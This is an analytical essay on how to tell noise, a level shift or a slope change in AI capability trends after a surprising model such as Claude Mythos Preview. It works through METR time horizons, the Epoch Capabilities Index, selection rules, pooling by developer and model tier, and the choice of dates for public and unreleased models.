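# Telling trend continuation from regime change after one surprising AI model

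## What one surprising model can mean, and how progress is measured

Researchers who follow AI progress plot the scores of successive models against time, fit a line, and extend it to forecast later models. Sometimes a new model lands far from the line. This may be noise, a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old pace, or the start of a new pace, which analysts often call a regime change. These readings lead to very different forecasts. For example, a measure that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. One extra doubling at the start of the year would make that sixteenfold, while a drop in the doubling time to two months would make it 64-fold.

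The running example is Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. The *System Card* (2026) places the model above Anthropic's earlier capability trend, though with large error bars, and estimates that the trend steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where one splits it. Anthropic said it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

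### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure.

The procedure starts with people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable timings it uses estimates, and this is the usual case at the long end: as of January 2026, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The model then attempts each of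 roughly 230 tasks several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. To these results METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives as

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so $h$ is the 50% point. With a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 per doubling of task length, for example, a model succeeds on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, and reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, and METR (2026) warns that the two are not fully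 independent estimates, so a jump in both should not count as two separate surprises.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model runs. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. The 50% success rate also averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, that agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

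Analysts usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, then after $T$ months

$$h = h_0 \cdot 2^{T/D} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log_2 h = \log_2 h_0 + \frac{T}{D}$$

and steady doubling becomes a straight line that climbs one unit per doubling time. Kwa and colleagues put $D$ at about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. The straight line is an empirical finding: for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve. It also makes residuals easy to read, a residual being a model's score minus the score that the earlier trend predicts for its date. Suppose the trend predicts four hours and the model reaches eight. The residual is one doubling, so with a doubling time of four months the model is four months early.

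METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It posted that warning on 8 May 2026, in the same update that added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The time horizon is therefore a poor gauge of how far this model jumped.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it

Single benchmarks run out even faster; Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, puts their useful life at one to three years. Its remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that it estimates from results on many benchmarks. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. A pupil who gets 60% on a hard exam may be abler than one who gets 90% on an easy exam, and if enough pupils sit both exams, a statistician can work out from the marks how hard each exam was and how able each pupil is. In the ECI, models take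 the place of pupils and benchmarks the place of exams:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

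Epoch AI's equation is the same as METR's except for the labels. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

The zero and the unit of the ECI are arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, points out that adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score. Neither does stretching the whole scale, if the slopes are flattened to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150; on the paper's original scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65. So it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences are meaningful, and so is the ratio of two slopes, because the unit cancels. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling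 of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Epoch AI refits all the scores jointly as results come in, which can shift old scores slightly, so an analyst should take a whole series from one edition.

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Anthropic says AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores because few models and evaluations link the internal results to the external ones.

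The error bars on Claude Mythos Preview's AECI are wide because most of the benchmarks are below its level. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a model at 165 should score 98.4% and a model at 170 should score 99.4%. Near the middle of the curve, the same five index points would change the score by more than 20 percentage points. Distance from the trend is therefore hardest to measure for unusually strong models.

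Some critics doubt that even the differences mean much. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the spacing between ECI scores depends on assuming that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the models' order. He makes a related objection to the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719, so anyone who treats minutes as units of capability must conclude that one version update added more than all earlier progress in AI combined. This seems right as a warning against saying that "capability" grows at a definite rate. It matters less for the narrower question of whether the next models will fall on the old trend line of the same measure. One can check that forecast without knowing how much capability a point represents, provided the measure stays the same, which it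 often doesn't.

### Rival readings of a surprising score

A surprising result may just be noise. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, so a model can appear a full doubling above its trend through measurement error alone. An outlier is a model off the trend whose successors return to it, either because the measurement was wrong or because the model was a one-time oddity.

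If the advance is real, it may be a level shift, a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old rate from a new level. A training improvement would cause a level shift if every later model inherited it but no similar improvement followed. The advance may instead be part of a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a probable slope change in 2024, when several metrics began to climb faster at about the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The word "break" covers both level shifts and slope changes.

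Progress may also have been speeding up gradually, with no break, and the surprising model may be the first to make the acceleration visible.

The way progress is measured may also have changed. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days (on a slightly different set of models). METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Lewis suspects that a change in measurement also explains some of the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around then. They favoured the strengths of the new reasoning models and separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do, so an index that includes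 them could show acceleration even if progress were steady. He thinks a similar shift occurs in METR's suite where very short tasks give way to longer ones. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems. He says the evidence for his explanation is far from conclusive.

The readings predict different scores for later models, as the following table illustrates with assumed values. Releases come at equal intervals, and the earlier trend gains 4 index points per release. The latest model scores 156, so the trend predicts 160 for the next model. That model instead scores 166, a residual of +6.

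| Reading of the 166 | Next model | Model after that |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or outlier | 164 | 168 |
| Level shift of 6 points | 170 | 174 |
| Slope change, to 10 points per release | 176 | 186 |
| Smooth acceleration, each gain 1 point larger than the last | 169 | 177 |
| Change in measurement that lifts new models by 6 points | 170 (164 on the old benchmarks) | 174 (168 on the old benchmarks) |

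The smooth curve behind the fourth row runs 144, 147, 151, 156, 162. Its first four values are within a point of the straight line 144, 148, 152, 156, so an analyst could easily have mistaken it for one. The surprising model is still 4 points above the curve, so anyone who favours this reading has to assume some noise as well. The next release will barely help distinguish the curve from a level shift, since the curve predicts 169 and a level shift predicts 170, and the release after that will only begin to. To detect a change in measurement, researchers have to run old and new models on the same set of benchmarks. Scoring later models only on the new benchmarks will not reveal it, however many there are.

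### Bayes' rule, and why one model bears on the question only indirectly

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for weighing such readings against each other. In odds form it reads

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before the result} \times \text{Bayes factor}$$

where the Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed result is under one hypothesis than under the other. As an illustration, suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that any new release brings a break, which is odds of 1 to 9, and judges the surprising score four times as probable with a break as without one:

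$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 = \frac{4}{9}, \quad\text{a probability of } \frac{4}{13} \approx 31\%$$

Even after a result that looks striking, the trend may be more likely to have continued than to have broken. The conclusion depends as much on the starting odds as on the result, so the analyst should set those odds before seeing the score.

A break can be a level shift or a slope change, and only a slope change is a new rate of progress. Anyone who says the regime has changed is making a claim about models that do not exist yet. In the table's illustration, both kinds of break put the surprising model at exactly 166, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. An analyst who thought level shifts twice as likely as slope changes before seeing the score should still think so afterwards. The probability of a slope change does rise, from about 3% to about 10%, but only because the score makes "no break"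 less likely, which raises the probability of both kinds of break in proportion. The next model's score is the first that can distinguish them, since it would be 170 after a level shift and 176 after a slope change.

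## Choosing which models and developers to count

An analyst needs later models to tell a level shift from a slope change, and the conclusion can depend on which later models are counted. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 index points above the earlier trend and Opus 4.7 about 1 point above it. A fit to record-setting models leaves out Opus 4.7, because it scored below Mythos Preview, and the jump looks like a break in the trend. In a fit to all of Anthropic's mainline releases, Opus 4.7 is the first model after the surprise and lies almost on the old line, so Mythos Preview looks like a one-off. If the analyst keeps a separate series for each size of model, Opus 4.7 continues the Opus series and Mythos Preview looks like the start of a new product line.

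### Record-setting models

Epoch AI and METR have usually fitted trends only to record-setting models. This suits the question of what the best available model can do, and it excludes small, cheap models not built to compete at the frontier. In ECI data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found 13 successive records among reasoning models, and a straight line fitted to them rises 14 points a year.

Under the rule, a model that sets a record adds a point to the fit, but a weaker result shows up only as a longer wait for the next record. Claude Fable 5 set the last record in those data, with 162.5 on 9 June 2026. Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July with 161.6, about two points below Epoch AI's line for that date, so it is not in the fit. If it had scored two points above the line, it would have set a record of 165.8 and raised the line.

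The 84-day wait between Fable 5 and 1 September is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. The average wait between the 13 records was 53 days, but the same series had included waits of 96 and 104 days without any lasting slowdown. An analyst can show the wait on the chart by carrying the best score forward to the date of the analysis. On 1 September that score was still 162.5, while the extended trend line was at about 165.2.

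This asymmetry does the most harm just after a surprising model. For example, if the trend is 12 points a year and a model scores 6 points above it, successors that return to the old trend can't set a record for six months. During that time, a records-only chart ends at the surprising model and appears to steepen, even though every new release is evidence that the surprising model was an outlier.

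Counting only record-setting models also favors scores that are too high by chance. GPT-5 Pro counts as a record because it beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval for its score runs from 148.9 to 152.5. Suppose two models are equally able and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly the precision of Fable 5's score. The higher score will be 1.1 points too high on average. With four such models, the excess is 2.1 points. So if more developers have models near the frontier, the record can rise by a point without any model being better than before.

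Whether a model sets a record also depends on which models it is compared with. Epoch AI keeps separate lists for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Five of its ten non-reasoning records came after o1-mini, a reasoning model, and none of those five would have been a record on a combined list. Four scored lower than o1-mini, and the fifth, GPT-4.5, beat o1-mini but not o1.

### Epoch AI's four ways of preparing the data

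To check that its finding of an acceleration did not depend on the selection rule, Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways.

| Preparation | What enters the fit | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Each model that scored strictly higher than all earlier ones | Following the frontier, and comparing with earlier analyses |
| Named releases | Mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | Keeping disappointing releases in the data |
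| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day, carried forward until the next record | Counting the time between records |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between each record and the next, read off daily | Removing the effect of more frequent releases |

A fit to named releases includes some disappointing results that a fit to records leaves out. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, slightly below the 150 of GPT-5, which was released three months earlier. But the analyst has to decide what counts as a minor variant. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models, and GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored between 1.8 and 3.0 points above the standard versions released on the same days. An analyst who used standard versions before a suspected break and Pro versions after it would create an apparent jump of that size.

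The daily interpolated version corrects for changes in release frequency. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by a steady 12 points a year, and the developer releases it every six months. On an average day, the newest public model is three months old and so three points behind the internal one. If the developer switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a month, or half a point. This adds 2.5 points to the daily maximum, so a year that spans the switch shows 14.5 points of progress, although the internal model improved by only 12. Drawing straight lines between releases removes the lag and keeps the slope at 12 points a year. However, interpolation can't cover the time since the latest record, because the line needs a next record to end at.

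Release frequency also affects how much weight each period gets. Epoch AI fits its lines by unweighted least squares, so every point counts equally. Seven of the 13 reasoning records fall in the last eight months of a 21-month span, which gives those months disproportionate influence on a fit to the records. When testing forecasts on the two release-based versions, Epoch AI averaged the errors once over releases and once over interpolated days, so that periods with many releases would not dominate.

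Daily values turn those 13 records into 636 rows without adding any information, so a standard error that treats the rows as independent would be about seven times too small. Epoch AI dropped blocks covering 10% of the days at a time in its stability checks on daily data, which is a more sensible test than dropping single days.

Epoch AI's broad conclusions held in all four versions, so release frequency alone is unlikely to have produced the 2024 acceleration. The versions don't show whether the whole industry accelerated or only one company did, because three of them follow the best model from any developer and the fourth combines three developers.

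### One line for the industry, or one per developer

Pooling every developer into a single frontier can show a break in trend when no developer's own trend has changed. If developer A is at 160 points and gains 10 a year, while developer B is at 154 and gains 16, B overtakes A after one year. The slope of the frontier then rises from 10 to 16, although neither developer changed pace. The highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards, so steady developers with different slopes will produce apparent accelerations but never apparent slowdowns.

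Totals behave in the same way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic roughly tenfold, and the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share of revenue grew.

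Pooling developers can also hide a real break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) split this frontier by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024 on the discussion forum LessWrong. On this reading, the 2024 break came from OpenAI, which sped up, overtook the others and held the frontier for a while, so the industry's trend nearly matched OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Since Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before the two breaks, it was also faster after them.

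Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. Each rate in the table is the gain between two models divided by the time between their releases. This is cruder than a fitted line, but it shows where each figure comes from.

| Developer | From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 |
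| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

The dates agree with nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI's pace changes in September 2024, with a jump of 7.6 points in the five weeks between GPT-4o and o1-mini and a steeper slope afterwards, while Anthropic's pace hardly changes until late 2025. The size of OpenAI's speed-up is much less certain. Its early slope of 2 points a year is measured from GPT-4, whose 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, and would be considerably steeper if GPT-4's score were a few points lower.

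The industry line could hardly have shown Anthropic's break, because OpenAI set ten of the 13 reasoning records behind the line, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. This split in the records also explains why two doublings of pace did not make the frontier advance four times as fast. nostalgebraist uses the lack of a fourfold speed-up to suggest that Anthropic's break was the reasoning-model speed-up arriving late.

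The developer's own series of models seems a better starting point than the industry-wide trend for deciding what a surprising model means. A developer's staff, methods and computing budget mostly carry over to its next model, and much less to a competitor's. The industry-wide trend is still the right one for forecasting what the best available model will score.

### One series per size tier

Even models from one company may not belong on the same trend line. Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points higher. If the last row of the table ended at Opus 4.8, Anthropic's recent slope would be 16 points a year instead of 22. So most of the apparent speed-up depends on whether Fable 5, which is outside the Opus family, counts as part of the same series.

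Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* makes the case for separating tiers. It cites leaked information that Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier, larger than Opus. If Anthropic reached the higher score by using an unusually large amount of computing power, progress may slow again as computing power returns to its trend. If each tier has its own series, a larger model starts a new line and leaves the slope of the old one unchanged.

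dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores under several such rules. With a jump allowed at the first Mythos model and the Sonnet models left out, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. With the Mythos models left out as well, the recent line climbed 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Those two slopes cannot both last, since the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Opus was partly catching up because Anthropic could now train it on outputs from Mythos models, a technique called distillation. If so, the tiers are not independent series, and the steep Opus line is a poor guide to Anthropic's long-run pace.

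It also matters whether unreleased models count. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, while METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone is not enough, but finds that a jump plus a smaller change of slope fits well.

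The rule for including models should be the same on both sides of the suspected break, even if that means using less data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026, and one from 2022. If internal models are common in the recent part of a series but rare in the older part, the series shifts from mostly tracking what the company has sold to tracking what it has built. That change could add to the slope. An analyst can test for this by also fitting the public models alone and reporting both figures.

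### Borrowing strength from other developers

A series limited to one developer and one tier may contain only a few models, so its estimated slope will be noisy. Including other developers' models can make the estimate more stable, but those models may follow a different trend.

If adding other developers' models lowers a developer's estimated speed-up, there are two possible explanations. The developer's early models may have happened to improve slowly, which made its later pace look more exceptional than it was, and the wider sample corrects for this. Infobae reports that METR has a similar worry about its own estimate for Anthropic, since growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Alternatively, the developer may really have sped up, and others that had no break at the time pull the estimate down. If nostalgebraist is right about the dates, OpenAI was already on its faster slope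 by late 2025, so including its models could hide part of a real change at Anthropic. As an illustration, if two developers start at the same pace and one speeds up by a factor of 1.9 while the other holds steady, their average pace rises by a factor of only 1.45.

Partial pooling is a compromise between using one developer's models alone and treating all developers as identical. The analyst fits a slope for each developer and then moves it towards the common slope, further if the developer's own data are noisy:

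$$b_{\text{pooled}} = w\,b_{\text{developer}} + (1-w)\,b_{\text{common}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the developer's slope, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true slopes across developers. If developers differ a lot, $\tau$ is large and the developer's own slope gets most of the weight. If the developer has few or imprecise scores, $s$ is large and the common slope gets more weight.

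As an illustration, suppose a developer's slope is 29 points a year with a standard error of 4, the common slope is 14, and $\tau$ is 5. Then

$$w = \frac{25}{25+16} \approx 0.61, \qquad b_{\text{pooled}} \approx 0.61 \times 29 + 0.39 \times 14 \approx 23$$

The developer still looks much faster than the rest, but by 9 points a year rather than 15. This formula only works if all the slopes are on the same scale, so it can't combine an AECI slope for Anthropic with a public ECI slope for the industry.

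The earlier slope also needs partial pooling before one takes the ratio. If it was 15 with a standard error of 2, and the common slope was 14 in that period as well, pooling moves it only to about 14.9. The slope ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6 because the steep recent slope is less certain and so shrinks more toward the common slope.

The method's main weakness is that the slopes of only three or four frontier developers give a very rough estimate of $\tau$, which measures how much developers differ in general. In the illustration, a $\tau$ of 2 would give a pooled slope of 17, and a $\tau$ of 10 would give about 27, so it is worth reporting the result for several values. The method also assumes that, before looking at the scores, the analyst had no reason to expect this developer to be faster than the others. An analyst with good evidence that the developer has an unusual advantage should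 move its slope less.

### Siblings, checkpoints and noisy scores

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day in July 2026, with ECI scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. Models released together like this usually share training data, methods and staff, so an advance that lifts one tends to lift the others. Counting them as three separate confirmations of a new trend would overstate the evidence. If the deviations of $n$ models from the trend have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information about their common deviation as

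$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With three siblings and an assumed correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.15 models.

Checkpoints are versions of a model saved at different stages of its training, and they overlap even more. On METR's chart, two of Anthropic's unreleased models each share a date with a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. dprkay infers that the models in each pair are checkpoints of one pre-trained model. If the inference is right, the four models represent two training efforts, and an unweighted fit counts each effort twice.

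The simplest remedy is to keep one model per training run, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as the last checkpoint or the largest sibling. Always choosing the highest scorer would again favor lucky measurements. An analyst who wants to keep all the models can estimate uncertainty by resampling whole families, so that siblings enter or leave the fit together.

Scores also differ in precision. Judging by their 90% intervals, GPT-5.1's ECI has a standard error of about 0.7 points and GPT-5.5 Pro's about 1.8. Weighting each score by the inverse of its squared error would give GPT-5.1 more than six times the influence. That is too much, because even a perfectly measured model would not lie exactly on the line. A better weight is

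$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \omega^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the measurement error of model $i$ and $\omega$ is the ordinary scatter of true capabilities around the trend. With an assumed $\omega$ of 1.5 points, GPT-5.1 counts only twice as much as GPT-5.5 Pro. The extra term matters for detecting breaks, since the newest and strongest models tend to have the widest intervals and would otherwise have little say in the slope. It also avoids an absurd result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that anchor the ECI scale. On paper their scores have no error at all and would receive infinite weight.

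These weights treat each score's error as independent. But Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so one misjudged benchmark can shift many models' scores at once. To account for this, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index on 500 resampled versions of the data and refits the trend each time. The spread of the 500 slopes then includes the shared errors, although each fit still gives every record equal weight.

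## Choosing the date for each model

Changing a model's date moves its point sideways on the chart, which on a rising trend changes the residual, as an error in the score would. Anthropic's trend through Claude Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 index points a year, so dating a model one month earlier adds 1.1 points to its residual. On a trend of 29 points a year, it adds 2.4.

### Six candidate dates

A developer finishes training a model, its staff start using it, and outside testers evaluate it. The developer also announces the model, releases it to selected customers and finally offers it to everyone. The order varies, and several of these events often happen on the same day.

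| Date | Question it suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | How fast does research produce better models? | Developers seldom publish it |
| First internal use | When could the model start helping to build its successors? | Staff may use several early versions |
| Outside evaluation | When did independent testers know what the model could do? | Depends on the testers' schedule |
| Announcement | When did competitors and governments learn what was possible? | May come before outsiders have access |
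| Restricted access | When could selected users, such as cyber defenders, act on it? | Access may widen in several steps |
| General release | When did the public meet the new capability? | Depends on safety and business decisions |

The end of training is the best of these dates for measuring the pace of research, because the later dates also depend on testing, marketing and spare computing power.

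The date of first internal use matters for claims that AI is speeding up its own development, because a model can help only with work done after staff have access to it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored close to the old trend, so some readers concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not accelerated Anthropic's research. Whether they are right depends on when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview and how much work on Opus 4.7 remained then, and hardly at all on the nine days between the two announcements.

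dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a better model affects the trend, because training takes time and researchers have to learn to use the model well. For improvements to pre-training, the first stage of training, the guess is three to six months. But when dprkay let the slope change ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview on METR's chart, the slope ratio only moved from 1.63 to 1.69.

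Safety assessments often cover the models that exist inside a company on a given day. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discusses Anthropic's "July 15th models". METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Release dates are of little use for such assessments because Anthropic can run a model internally long before releasing it.

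METR and Epoch AI both use release dates for their trends, which is practical because outsiders can find a release date for almost every public model. But the dates can be ambiguous. Epoch AI lists a model called GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) with a release date of 25 January 2024. If the label is right, the listed date is at least eight weeks late, equivalent to about one index point on Epoch AI's trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The model scored slightly below GPT-4, so the error would affect a trend fitted to all releases but not one fitted only to record scores.

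### How a changing lag distorts the slope

Release dates give the right pace of research as long as the lag between training and release stays the same. Suppose that capability rises by $b$ points for each month that passes between the ends of two training runs. One model finishes training at time $t_1$ and comes out $L_1$ months later. Another finishes at $t_2$ and comes out $L_2$ months later. The second model scores $b(t_2 - t_1)$ points more than the first, and dividing by the time between the releases gives the slope on a release-date chart:

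$$b_{\text{apparent}} = b\,\frac{t_2-t_1}{(t_2-t_1)+(L_2-L_1)}$$

If the two lags are equal, the slope is $b$, because using release dates moves every point to the right by the same distance.

Suppose a developer cuts the lag between finishing training and releasing a model from six months to three over a year. The first model finishes training in January and comes out in July. The second finishes the following January and comes out in April. The releases are nine months apart but reflect twelve months of progress, so research seems 1.33 times (12/9) as fast as it really is. If the lag had instead grown from three months to six, the releases would have been fifteen months apart, and research would have seemed only 0.8 times as fast as it really is.

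The false speed-up can't last, because the lag can't fall below zero. Once the lag settles at three months, the slope returns to $b$, on a line three months of progress higher than the old one. So a shrinking lag looks like a slope change at first and like a level shift after the lag settles.

This limit lets an analyst check whether a changing lag could explain a speed-up on its own. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. If the pace of research had not changed, twelve months of releases would have to cover 22.8 months of research to produce that figure. The lag would have to shrink by 10.8 months, which seems very unlikely because it means Anthropic was holding back finished models for most of a year in autumn 2025. A reduction of one or two months is much easier to believe, and would make progress look 1.08 to 1.17 times as fast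 as it was.

Lags can also vary from one model to the next without drifting in either direction, which adds scatter but doesn't systematically change the slope. For example, lags with a standard deviation of one month add 1.1 points of scatter to a trend of 13.6 points a year, and more to a steeper trend.

### Re-dating Claude Mythos Preview

METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the restricted launch on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, became publicly available on 9 June. Anthropic treats Mythos Preview as an April release in its analysis. Epoch AI's table has no April entry for it, and the first model of the class listed there is Fable 5.

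Anthropic's estimate of 5.8 points above trend uses the April date. If an analyst moves the same score to 9 June, 63 days later, the trend line has time to rise by

$$13.6 \times \frac{63}{365} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

and the residual falls to about 3.5. Put in terms of time, the model was about five months ahead of the trend when Anthropic announced it, and the same score was about three months ahead when the public could first use a model of this class. The comparison is reasonably fair, because Anthropic had usually announced its earlier models and released them on the same day, so their points stay put under either rule. It does assume that Fable 5 was no better than Mythos Preview. If Anthropic improved the model between April and June, Fable 5's own score belongs at the June date.

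Moving Mythos Preview alone to mid-March would raise its residual to about 6.7, but this would compare an evaluation date with the release dates of earlier models. Outside testers may have seen some of those before release too. If the analyst instead switches every model from its release date to the end of its training, the residual changes by

$$b\,(L_{\text{Mythos}} - L_{\text{usual}})$$

where $L_{\text{Mythos}}$ is the lag for Mythos Preview and $L_{\text{usual}}$ is the lag for its predecessors, assumed equal for all of them. If the lags match, the residual is still 5.8. If Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for a month longer than usual, the residual rises to 6.9. So the restricted launch makes the model less surprising as an event for the public, and possibly more surprising as a result of research.

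The date can also change which models enter the fit. Claude Opus 4.7 fails to set a record only because Mythos Preview is dated to April. If the series counts only general releases, Opus 4.7 comes before the first Mythos-class model. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 then each score higher than every earlier Anthropic model, so all four enter a fit to Anthropic's records. An analyst who changes the date but keeps the old list of records will wrongly leave out Opus 4.7.

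Slopes over short periods depend even more on the date. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points more on Epoch AI's index than Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February. Suppose Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5. The gain then took 61 days if it is dated to Mythos Preview (7 April), or 124 days if it is dated to Fable 5 (9 June), which changes the slope from 45 points a year to 22.

### Dating unreleased models

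METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes models with no release date. The Indian Express reports that METR dated three of them by their completed training runs: July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. According to Infobae, METR had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, so Model 4's run finished while METR was still working.

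If a chart uses release dates for public models and training dates for internal ones, the internal models appear too early by the lag between training and release, which puts them too high on a rising trend. For example, a chart might show seven models at two-month intervals while research advances at a steady 15 points a year. The first four are public and lie exactly on the trend. The last three are internal, and the analyst dates them two months before they would have come out, which puts each one 2.5 points above the trend. A least-squares line through all seven rises 18.2 points a year, 1.21 times the true rate.

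That is more than enough to raise an estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, the increase that METR attributes to including newer, unreleased models. So in principle the increase could come from the dates instead of the pace of research. But mixed dates can't have created the whole effect. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's late-2025 break is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models, so the 1.7 needs another explanation.

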